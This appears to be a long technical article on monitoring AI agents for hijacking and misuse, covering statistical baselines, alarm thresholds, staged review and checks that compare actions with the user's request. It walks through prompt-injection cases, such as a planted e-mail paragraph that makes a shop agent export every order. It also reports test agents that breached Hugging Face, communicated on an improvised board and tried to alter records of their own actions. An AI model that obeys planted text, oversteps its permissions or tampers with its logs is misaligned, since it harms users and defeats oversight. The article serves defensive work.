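Resource use needs a similar breakdown. Google Cloud puts "intentional or runaway" use of computing power, tokens and bandwidth in one threat category, so an analyst can't tell from such a finding alone whether there was an attacker. Suppose a session of the shop's agent uses 90,000 tokens instead of the usual 6,000. If 80,000 of them came from one long attachment, the analyst should check who sent it and whether the question required it. If they came from forty identical searches, a loop is the more likely cause, although planted text can also cause a loop.

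Some attacks build up over several messages. Suppose a customer asks about a parcel, says that a relative is waiting for one too, then claims to work for the shop and asks for all of the month's orders. Each message follows plausibly from the one before. The monitor can assign a level of access to each request, such as 1 for the customer's own orders, 2 for another person's and 3 for everyone's, and compare that level with the account's limit. This conversation goes from 1 to 3 on an account with a limit of 1. A customer who moves from a parcel to a refund changes the topic but stays at level 1, so a rise in access is a much better sign of an attack than a change of topic.

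### An agent that copies the catalogue

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example that Google uses to explain its anomaly detection service. An inventory agent has a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different offsets (the position in the catalogue where each batch starts) until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. There may be no error and no explicit breach of policy.

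If the catalogue has 12,000 items, the agent needs 120 calls, with offsets 0, 100, 200 and so on to 11,900. If the median session has 3 such calls with a MAD of 1, the robust score is 0.6745 × 117, or about 79, so a simple count is enough to flag the session. A Markov model might not flag it if it averages the anomaly score over calls. People who browse often ask for the next page, so a list_inventory call followed by another is ordinary, and 119 such transitions in a row have the same low average score as two.

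The count can't explain the repetition. The table compares three invented sessions with the same number of calls.

| | Outside user copies the catalogue | Agent stuck in a loop | Employee's stocktake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to list_inventory | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Different offsets | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Share of the catalogue retrieved | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Who started the session | A customer | Anyone | An employee |
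| Where the data went | To the customer | Nowhere | Into the stock report |

The offsets separate the loop from the other two sessions. Only the last two rows separate the copying from the stocktake, and a monitor that records just tool names and counts has neither. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* gives a similar example of a coding agent that normally makes 5 tool calls per session but makes 200 in a compromised one. The jump justifies an alert, but a large, legitimate bug fix could also take 200 calls.

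In Google's example, the statistical layer flags the session for its call volume and repetition. A language model then reads the whole exchange, identifies the large batches and jumping offsets as systematic scraping, and writes an explanation. If a case needs a closer look, a further layer examines the individual calls and the history of their arguments. The finding is labelled "Resource exhaustion", with a severity of Critical and a probability of 95%, and includes suggestions such as limiting how often the user can call the tool and requiring authorisation for bulk access.

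The 95% is the system's own estimate in an illustrative example and doesn't measure how often such findings are correct. The label could also mislead an analyst into treating the finding as only a load problem. The analyst might then slow the user down without checking whether a competitor now has the shop's stock levels and prices. If the catalogue is public anyway, the load may be the only harm.

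### Combining signals with the user's request

Each kind of deviation has common harmless causes, so a monitor does better when it combines several. Suppose 2% of the shop's harmless sessions open more orders than the customer's message calls for, 3% end in a reply with a download link, and each signal appears in 60% of attacks. At 400 sessions a day, the first signal alone flags 8 harmless sessions and the second flags 12. If the signals are independent, both appear in 0.06% of harmless sessions, or about one session every four days.

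But requiring both signals would reduce recall from 60% to 36%. Adding up weights is more flexible. The weight of a signal that is present is

weight = ln [ P(signal in an attacked session) / P(signal in a harmless session) ]

and the weight of an absent signal uses the probabilities of its absence. The first signal has a weight of ln(0.60 / 0.02), or 3.4, and the second a weight of 3.0. When either is absent, its weight is −0.9. A session with both scores 6.4, one with only the first scores 2.5, and one with neither scores −1.8. An attack that shows only one of these signals can still raise an alert if a third signal adds enough.

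The baseline shows how often a signal appears in normal sessions, so the monitor can measure how rare the signal is. To measure how strongly it points to an attack, the monitor also needs to know how often it appears in attacks. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's customers write in Finnish, and so do 0.5% of its attackers. The surprise of a Finnish message is −ln 0.005, or 5.3, compared with 3.9 for opening too many orders, but its weight as evidence of an attack is ln(0.005/0.005), which is zero. To estimate how often a signal appears in attacks, the builder has to stage attacks or rely on an analyst's judgement.

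The arithmetic is also wrong if the signals aren't independent. If half of the harmless sessions that open too many orders also end in a download link, the two signals together flag four harmless sessions a day instead of one every four days. The number of calls, the amount of text read and the cost all rise in any long session, so they should count as roughly one signal. Signals from different parts of the record, such as the device that started the session, the source of an argument and the destination of the data, are more likely to be independent.

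The user's request can also explain an unusual action. When a business customer asks for a list of last year's purchases, the agent does something rare, but the request accounts for all of it. The detector should compare each call with the request separately, or it may miss the few calls that don't serve the user's task among the many that do.

Comparing a session with the user's request may also work better in new applications than relying on learned patterns. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on the artificial runs in AgentDrift and tested them on the recordings from AgentDojo. The detectors did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, which uses the request for comparison and was not trained on either collection, reached 0.930 on the same recordings. But with the open language model the researchers used, most of its alerts would be false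 when attacks are rare.

Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request fails when the user is the attacker. The person who copies the catalogue asked for the items, so the agent's actions match the request exactly, as they do when a thief signs in with stolen credentials. In the shop, the planted paragraph is part of the customer's e-mail, so a monitor that treats the whole e-mail as the request would conclude that the customer had asked for the export. The monitor therefore also has to check what the sender is allowed to request. It needs evidence about identity and permissions to detect malicious requests, and can still use the comparison to detect when an innocent user's agent has taken instructions from somewhere else.

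### How two companies noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had hijacked the agents, so this wasn't prompt injection. The incident is still useful here because it left large records at both companies, and both have described how they noticed it.

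Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and that it discovered the break-in by correlating several signals. The early probes were weak signals, each below the level at which staff would have escalated it, according to a post from SANS, a security training organisation, by a co-author of a study of the incident. A monitor that judged each event alone could have recorded every probe without raising an alarm.

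The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A long run of failed, constantly changing attempts is unusual for most agents, and a monitor can count the failures if the log includes the outcome of each call. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the events from the log, which it says took hours instead of days. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

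On June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the board and agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

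The alert in June was correct, but staff underestimated how serious the activity was. A harmless explanation was available, because OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with one another. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the unintended communication rose sharply during training. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The growth in traffic and the earlier internet access were each evidence against the harmless explanation.

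OpenAI discovered its own role only after the attack had ended. On July 19, an internal tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, and the next day the company found evidence that its agents were responsible.

If OpenAI had learned its baseline of normal behaviour from the weeks when hundreds of agents were already using the board, one more agent posting there would have looked ordinary. An unusual total for the whole group would have been easier to notice than an unusual session. METR and Redwood also found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, so a monitor should read logs that the agent has no permission to change.

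### Attacks that look normal

Some harmful sessions, such as one in which an attacker steals a single customer's address, contain no useful deviation in the sequence of calls. Other attacks are meant only to stop an agent from finishing its work. Abbasi and colleagues point out that AgentDojo includes such attacks and counts them as successful whenever the agent doesn't complete the user's task. An agent that failed for an unrelated reason would therefore get the same label, and a monitor would have just as much trouble telling the attack from the unrelated failure.

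An attack whose steps match ordinary work leaves little for a session monitor to detect, and an attacker who knows the baseline can exploit this. For such attacks, the shop needs controls that work even when nothing looks unusual. For example, the order database can refuse any request from a customer's session for somebody else's order.

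## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

The builder has to decide how high a session's score must be to raise an alert. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, this threshold mostly determines how many harmless sessions analysts will have to read.

### A threshold from held-back sessions

Without recorded attacks, the builder can't look for a score that separates attacks from normal use. But the monitor can compare each new session with the harmless calibration sessions by computing a conformal p-value:

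p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new one) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration sessions. Suppose the shop has 999 of them and its monitor raises an alert when p is 0.01 or below. If four calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and the monitor raises an alert. If thirty do, p is 0.031, which is too high for an alert. This rule is equivalent to a fixed threshold, because a session raises an alert exactly when it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

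If a new harmless session comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that this result holds for practically any detector, however complicated, and any distribution of scores.

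The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would meet it by flagging 1% of harmless sessions, but would also catch only 1% of attacks. The guarantee also requires new harmless sessions to resemble the calibration set, and a new model version or tool can change those sessions overnight. The 1% is an average over all sessions. Employees' exports made up 40 of the shop's 10,000 past sessions, so the monitor could flag every one of them and still stay well below 1% overall.

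Unnoticed attacks in the calibration set can raise the alarm threshold. If the ten highest scores belong to such attacks, the threshold falls among them, and a new attack has to score higher than some of them to raise an alert.

The calibration set also has to be large enough. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration sessions, so with 50 sessions p never falls below about 0.02, and an alert at 0.01 can never happen. Even with enough sessions, the true false-positive rate varies because some calibration sets happen to contain more high scores than others. Bates and colleagues show that this rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold, here 10. The table applies this to a shop that has grown to 10,000 sessions a day.

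| Target rate | Calibration sessions | True rate in nine cases out of ten | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 54 to 156 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 84 to 117 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.005% to 0.3% | 0.5 to 30 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 0.05% to 0.16% | 5 to 16 |

A builder who needs more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that keeps the true false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen confidence. With 999 calibration sessions, a target of 1% and 90% confidence, the rule moves the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the sixth-highest. This lowers the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% from about 46% to about 7%, but the detector misses more attacks. At 90% confidence, the rule needs at least 230 calibration sessions for a 1% target (ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), rounded up) and 2,302 for a 0.1%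 target.

### From the false-positive rate to precision

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. To see what it means for an analyst, suppose that the monitor scores N sessions, that a share π of them are attacks, that its recall is r and that its false-positive rate is f. It raises N·π·r true alerts and N·(1 − π)·f false ones. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

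precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

If 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions are attacks, π is 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Recall | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Catching every attack would raise precision by less than one percentage point, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it almost sixfold, to 47%. That figure is optimistic for any one detector, because a stricter threshold usually lowers recall. If recall fell to 50%, precision would be 33%.

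The shop doesn't know π. With one attack a day instead of ten, precision in the first row would drop from 8% to 0.9%. Real detectors can do even worse. Abbasi and colleagues calculate a precision of 0.4% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 when one session in a thousand is an attack.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would reduce that share to 58%.

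Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Most of the anomaly detectors in the studies he compared had false-alarm rates far above his requirement. He did not think this settled the matter, and wrote that it would take just as much work to prove that detectors could never meet such a standard.

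He also doubted that people would tolerate even 50% false alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already distrust the device at that level. The shop's 47% is still poor by that standard.

Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't carry over directly to sessions, because it applies to events of about ten records each. The shop's 10,000 sessions contain about 50,000 tool calls. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a monitor that classifies whole sessions raises about 10 false alerts a day, and one that classifies every call raises about 50. Working with sessions therefore reduces false alerts, provided the monitor classifies each session only once.

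### Many tests on one session

A monitor with a separate threshold for each feature makes many decisions about a session. If 20 independent features each flag 1% of harmless sessions, the share flagged at least once is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

At 10,000 sessions a day, that means about 1,800 false alerts instead of 100.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the features. If each of 20 features has a limit of 0.05%, together they flag at most 1% of normal sessions. But a p-value can only be as low as 0.05% if there are at least 1,999 calibration sessions, and the limits are stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as call counts and costs are.

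It is usually better to combine the features into one score and set a single threshold for it. For example, the monitor can rank each feature of a session against the training data, use the most extreme of the 20 ranks as the session's score, and compare that score with those of the calibration sessions. The calibration scores already include the effect of any overlap between features, so the builder doesn't have to estimate it.

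The monitor also tests thousands of sessions every day. A team that cares about the share of alerts that are false, rather than the number of false alerts, can control that share with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. At the end of each day, the monitor sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, and raises alerts for the first k sessions. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alerts at or below q, on average over calibration sets.

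The shop's difficulty is the amount of calibration data. With 999 calibration sessions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. To keep false alerts to 10% of all alerts across the day's 10,000 sessions, the procedure would have to raise either no alerts or at least 100, so on a day with ten attacks it would usually raise none. With 9,999 calibration sessions, it could raise as few as ten.

Some textbook methods fail here because p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Fisher's combination test, for instance, pools many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new sessions as calibration sessions, the test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A team that wants to check each day's sessions as a whole for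 any attack needs their corrected version.

### Rescoring a session after every step

A monitor that scores a session only after it ends can't stop the export. Scoring the session after each call allows earlier action but, as with Skynet, every score is another chance for a false alarm. If the scores were independent, a session of twenty calls would again have an 18% chance of a false alarm. The real chance is usually lower because each score also covers the earlier calls, which makes it similar to the previous score. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in video tracking, where checking a p-value repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks significant inflates the number of false discoveries.

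The remedy is to score the calibration sessions in the same way. Sadhuka and colleagues replay each harmless run step by step, record its highest score, and set the threshold from these maxima. A session that scores 0.4, 1.1, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.5 is recorded as 2.3. Suppose the tenth-highest final score in the shop's calibration set is 3.0 and the tenth-highest maximum is 3.8. A monitor that rescores after every step should use 3.8, so that about 1% of harmless sessions will ever raise an alert.

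A limit on false alarms per step is weaker than a limit per session. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses successful agent runs to set a conformal threshold that flags only a chosen share of normal steps. This suits the paper's purpose of finding the faulty steps in a run that has already failed. On live sessions, the same threshold would flag long harmless runs far too often, because each step is another chance for a false alarm.

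Sadhuka and colleagues also use a more elaborate score, the ratio

M = P(scores so far, in a bad run) / P(scores so far, in a good run)

In a good run, this ratio, M, behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, so a monitor that alerts when M reaches 100 flags at most 1% of good runs, however long they last. This limit holds only if both probabilities are known. The researchers estimate the ratio from runs labelled as successful or unsuccessful, and because the estimate can be wrong, they still set the threshold from the maxima. The shop has no recorded hijacks, so it can't estimate the ratio this way.

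A single threshold is simpler than *E-valuator* and may not perform much worse. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold with two versions of *E-valuator* on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. On the mathematics problems, *E-valuator* caught more wrong solutions but flagged them much later, while the single threshold raised its alarms about halfway through. One version of *E-valuator* also exceeded its false-alarm target with one of the two models tested.

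The quality of the score mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues accepted false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, they caught over 90% of the wrong ones using scores from a model trained to check each step, and about half using the solving model's own confidence. Neither experiment involved hijacked agents, so they support the method of setting the threshold but don't establish what share of attacks it would catch.

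### 610 flagged sessions at Snowflake

In October 2026 Snowflake published a rare count of what reviewers found behind an agent monitor's alerts. They examined 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

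Even if every unresolved case turned out to be real, precision would be only 8%. The detector looks for dangerous activity, mainly misuse by the agent's own user, rather than departures from a learned baseline, so the figures don't measure the method in this report. The detector's recall is also unknown, because the reviewers read only the sessions it picked out and couldn't count the cases it missed. Snowflake itself says the results don't represent production accuracy.

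Most of the false alerts came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context. A stricter confidence threshold would probably have removed real cases along with the false ones.

Another version of the post omits the 610 sessions but gives the daily volume. Snowflake runs the detector on about 18,000 internal agent runs a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. Since almost all runs are presumably harmless, the false-positive rate must also be below roughly 0.2%. If the same share of alerts were confirmed as in the review, about one of those 36 would be real. The two figures may describe different versions of the detector, but together they illustrate how a detector can have a very low false-positive rate and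 still have very low precision.

Conventional security monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks. In 49% of cases, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but that activity had a business reason.

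### Working back from an alert budget

A team can start with how many alerts it can read. If it can spend five hours a day on agent alerts and each takes 15 minutes, it can read 20 a day. With 10,000 sessions a day, that allows a false-positive rate of 0.2%, or slightly less to leave room for real attacks. With 9,999 calibration sessions, the threshold for a 0.2% rate is the twentieth-highest score, and false alerts will probably average between 13 and 28 a day.

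The analysts who review the monitor's alerts also handle alerts from every other security tool. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation receives roughly 100 security alerts a day, and the largest receive close to 1,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the shop's monitor would double the workload of the median organisation's analysts.

The alarm budget depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, describes a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. A shop that doubles its number of sessions without changing the threshold also doubles its false alerts.

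Limiting false positives can change which detector looks best. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computer systems and measured the share of attacks each detector found while raising at most ten false positives a day.

| Detector | False positives a day at its own threshold | Recall there | Recall within ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
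| Signatures of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Short sequences of events | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Combined signals on linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Baselines that raise alerts on their own lose most of their value under the budget. The last detector also uses the baselines, but it adds up weak signals about the same person, device or service and gives less weight to signals that occur often. Its advantage is probably overstated, because the simulation provides every log and every identifier needed to link them. On one set of real sign-in logs, Canale's detectors found the staged attacks within the budget only once. With ten times as many machines and users, recall within the same budget fell by half.

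A team can also skip the threshold and read the 20 highest-scoring sessions each day. This keeps the workload constant, but analysts have to wait until the day is over, and on a day with 60 attacks they would miss at least 40.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A budget limits the number of alerts without showing whether they are worth reading. For that, the builder has to compare what the two kinds of mistake cost. If a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs C, and correct decisions cost nothing, an alert is worthwhile when

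P(attack) ≥ F / (F + C)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the theory behind such rules. For costs of 1 and 5, the formula gives a threshold of 1/6. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, instead divides the smaller cost by the larger, which gives 1/5. The two methods give similar thresholds when one cost is far larger than the other.

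Suppose a false alarm costs the shop $10 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $5,000. An alert is then worth reading if the chance of an attack is at least 0.2%, so alerts would be well worth reading even at a precision of 8%. This calculation assumes that analysts read the five-hundredth alert as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted.

An anomaly score isn't a probability, so the builder can't apply the formula to it directly. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose the threshold by its expected cost, using both costs and the probability of an intrusion. In the terms used here, the daily cost is

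C·N·π·(1 − r) + F·N·(1 − π)·f

The builder computes it for several thresholds, taking f from the calibration sessions and r from staged attacks. The recall figures below are invented.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Daily cost with ten attacks a day | Daily cost with one attack every ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 90% | $6,000 | $1,050 |
| 0.1% | 70% | $15,100 | $250 |

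With ten attacks a day, the shop should accept about 100 false alerts. With one attack every ten days, it should accept only 10 false alerts, although it will then miss 30% of attacks. Nobody knows the true attack rate, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible rates and see whether the choice of threshold changes.

A missed attack can also do more damage through some agents than through others. Suppose 500 of the shop's daily sessions belong to agents that can export customer data in bulk, and 9,500 to agents that can open only one order at a time. A false-positive rate of 2% for the first group and 0.1% for the second gives about 20 false alerts a day, the same total as a uniform rate of 0.2%, but analysts spend half their time on the sessions that could do the most damage. Each group then needs its own calibration set, with at least 49 sessions for the 2% threshold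 and 999 for the 0.1% threshold, and preferably several times as many.

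## Reviewing and acting on an alert

Once the monitor raises an alert, the security team has to find out whether the session was an attack and, if so, stop the agent from doing more damage. Because nobody can read 10,000 sessions a day, teams review them in stages. Each stage passes only some of its sessions on to the next, which is slower and more expensive.

### Review in stages

A typical arrangement starts with a cheap statistical pass over all sessions. A language model then reviews the flagged sessions, and a person reviews those it also flags. If the language model's review costs the shop 5 cents per session, reviewing every session would cost $500 a day, while reviewing the 109 sessions flagged at a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90% would cost about $5. Analysts would need 27 hours to review all 109 at 15 minutes each, so the language model filters them first.

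The three layers of Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, shown in the catalogue example, are all automatic. The statistical layer discards most of the normal traffic, and people get involved only when findings appear in Security Command Center, Google's console for security problems. The service is in Private Preview, according to Help Net Security.

Snowflake uses a language model at both stages. A light model screens every run, and a stronger one reassesses the flagged runs with added context, such as the user's role and authority. Both return a decision, the evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score in a fixed format. Before either model reads a run, software removes access keys and user identities. A builder who copies this step should replace each name with a role so the models can still tell an employee from a customer.

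Snowflake tested the design on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. The added context removed false alerts, but the trial doesn't measure whether the detector would have noticed a tester who went beyond that scope.

### What a second stage gains and loses

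A second stage can only remove alerts, so it raises precision but lowers recall. Suppose the shop has ten attacks a day and adds a language model that, tested by itself, catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless sessions.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pass alone | 9 | 100 | 8% | 90% |
| With a second stage whose errors are independent | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 81% |
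| With a second stage that errs on the same harmless sessions | 8.1 | 60 | 12% | 81% |

If the errors were independent, analysts would read about 18 alerts in four and a half hours, which fits the five-hour budget. The last row is more realistic because the 100 harmless sessions that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like attacks. In that row, the model flags 60 of them. It could still flag only 10% of all harmless sessions on average, because most of the others are easy to recognize as harmless.

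Shared errors affect recall differently. If the language model would miss only attacks that the statistical pass has already missed, recall stays at 90% after the second stage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of a two-stage check on the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent. In auto mode, a language model checks risky tool calls before they run. The first stage is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the same input again, this time reasoning step by step.

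| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of the calls the first stage flagged, the second stage let through about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the real dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a session monitor would perform, because the check looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from a baseline.

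More careful reasoning can correct a hasty judgement, but it can't supply a fact missing from the input. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a code submission but hadn't agreed to overwrite its history. To keep the two stages from making the same mistakes, the builder should give the second one information the first lacks, such as the account's permissions or the shop's record of approved exports.

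A second-stage reviewing model that reads tool results also reads any instructions planted in them. For example, an order note claiming that the session is an authorised security test might mislead the reviewing model as well as the agent. Permissions and approvals should therefore come from the company's own systems and never from the text of the session.

### How AlignmentCheck compares actions with the request

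*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source collection of security checks for agents. One of them, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The model receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action, including any reasoning the agent wrote. The model then describes the action, assesses whether it fits the request and returns true or false.

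The instructions to the model make it slow to raise an alarm:

- an action related to the request passes, even if it contributes only indirectly;
- an unrelated action without any effect, such as waiting, also passes;
- an unrelated action that has an effect counts as misaligned;
- in case of doubt, the action passes.

In a test run from AgentDojo, the user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened the first site, and the model passed the action after 0.86 seconds. The agent then opened a site the user hadn't mentioned. The model flagged this after 1.49 seconds, before the agent had sent any messages.

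Another example shows why AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results. A shopping agent searched for Halloween costumes, but the result contained no products, only a planted request, written as if from the user, to see saved apartments instead. The agent concluded that the user had changed the request. The judging model's input included the agent's switch from costumes to apartments but not the planted text. Six judging models all flagged the switch, although the smallest gave a confused explanation about a product search. A real change of mind would look much the same, so the software should update its record of the request when, and only when, a new message arrives from the signed-in user.

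Planted text can still reach the judging model if the agent repeats it in its reasoning. Meta accepts this risk because agents often say why they are acting, for instance that a website told them to transfer money. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In its tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Also removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

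An anomaly detector answers a different question: whether the session is unusual. The two answers can differ.

| Session | Unusual for this agent? | Serves a goal the user didn't set? |
|---|---|---|
| A business customer asks for last year's orders | Yes | No |
| A user has the agent copy the catalogue | Yes | No |
| A planted order note makes the agent look up another customer's address | No | Yes |
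| A poisoned tool makes the invoice agent fetch thirty invoices | Yes | Yes |

AlignmentCheck could clear the first session, catch the third and confirm the fourth. In the second, the user is the attacker, so only the anomaly score and the user's permissions can help. A builder who runs AlignmentCheck only on sessions with high anomaly scores will miss the third kind, which has normal scores. The builder should therefore also run it on a small random sample of sessions with normal scores, and every time a session uses one of the most dangerous tools.

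### What the reviewer needs

To judge an agent's action, a security team may need to know what the user asked for, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the assignment, according to Help Net Security. The reviewer also needs the event that raised the score and the normal sessions with which the monitor compared it. For the shop's hijacked session, the alert could contain the following:

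| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Where is my parcel? The full e-mail is attached |
| Started by | A customer, by e-mail |
| Permissions used | The agent's own account, which may export orders |
| Event that raised the score | export_orders, range: all, at 10:14:08, with 7.60 of the total surprise of 9.45 |
| Read just before | The customer's e-mail and order 58213 |
| Normal sessions | In 2,000 sessions about one parcel, no export ever followed read_order |
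| Where the data went | A download link, sent to the customer at 10:14:15 |
| Recent changes | No new agent or model version this week |

With this information, an analyst could reach a verdict in a minute or two. The request doesn't call for an export, the data left the company, and no software update explains the change. The alert must show the e-mail as the plain text the model received, because the planted paragraph's pale type is nearly invisible in the formatted version. Any explanation written by a language model should appear next to the original events, since the smallest judging model in Meta's example reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

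Many companies would have to assemble such a summary by hand. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by the vendor Salt Security. Over six in ten thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before, and only 12.5% could consistently trace every agent's path from the first instruction to the outcome.

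Investigations also appear to be slow. In Abnormal AI's November 2026 survey, just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to completing the investigation and repair. This covers all behavioural anomalies, including those unrelated to agents. Respondents most often said that false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity kept them from using baselines more widely.

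IT Brew reports that 87% of security teams said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation, yet nearly half rated their organisations as ineffective at baselining agents. Both can be true if most of the baselines describe people rather than agents. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal, says that companies lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends giving each agent an owner who defines its normal behaviour. This would also shorten reviews, because the analyst would know whom to ask about an unusual export.

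Abnormal AI sells automated investigation and response for agents, so it benefits when companies believe that their own investigations are slow. However, a survey by another vendor, Trellix, also suggests that they are slow. The 600 security chiefs surveyed said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

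### After the session or before the next call

The shop's hijacked agent sent the download link seven seconds after the export. A check before each tool call can prevent that, whereas a four-hour investigation would finish too late.

| | Review after the session | Check before the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the user | None | Roughly a second per call with AlignmentCheck |
| Evidence available | The whole session | Only the steps so far |
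| Harm prevented | Later misuse of the data, and repeat attacks | The harmful call itself |
| Cost of a false alarm | An analyst's time | A blocked or delayed user |

If AlignmentCheck took as long as it did in the AgentDojo example, checking all five of the shop's calls would add 4 to 7.5 seconds to a 13-second session. People might notice that delay in a live chat, but they wouldn't while waiting for an e-mail.

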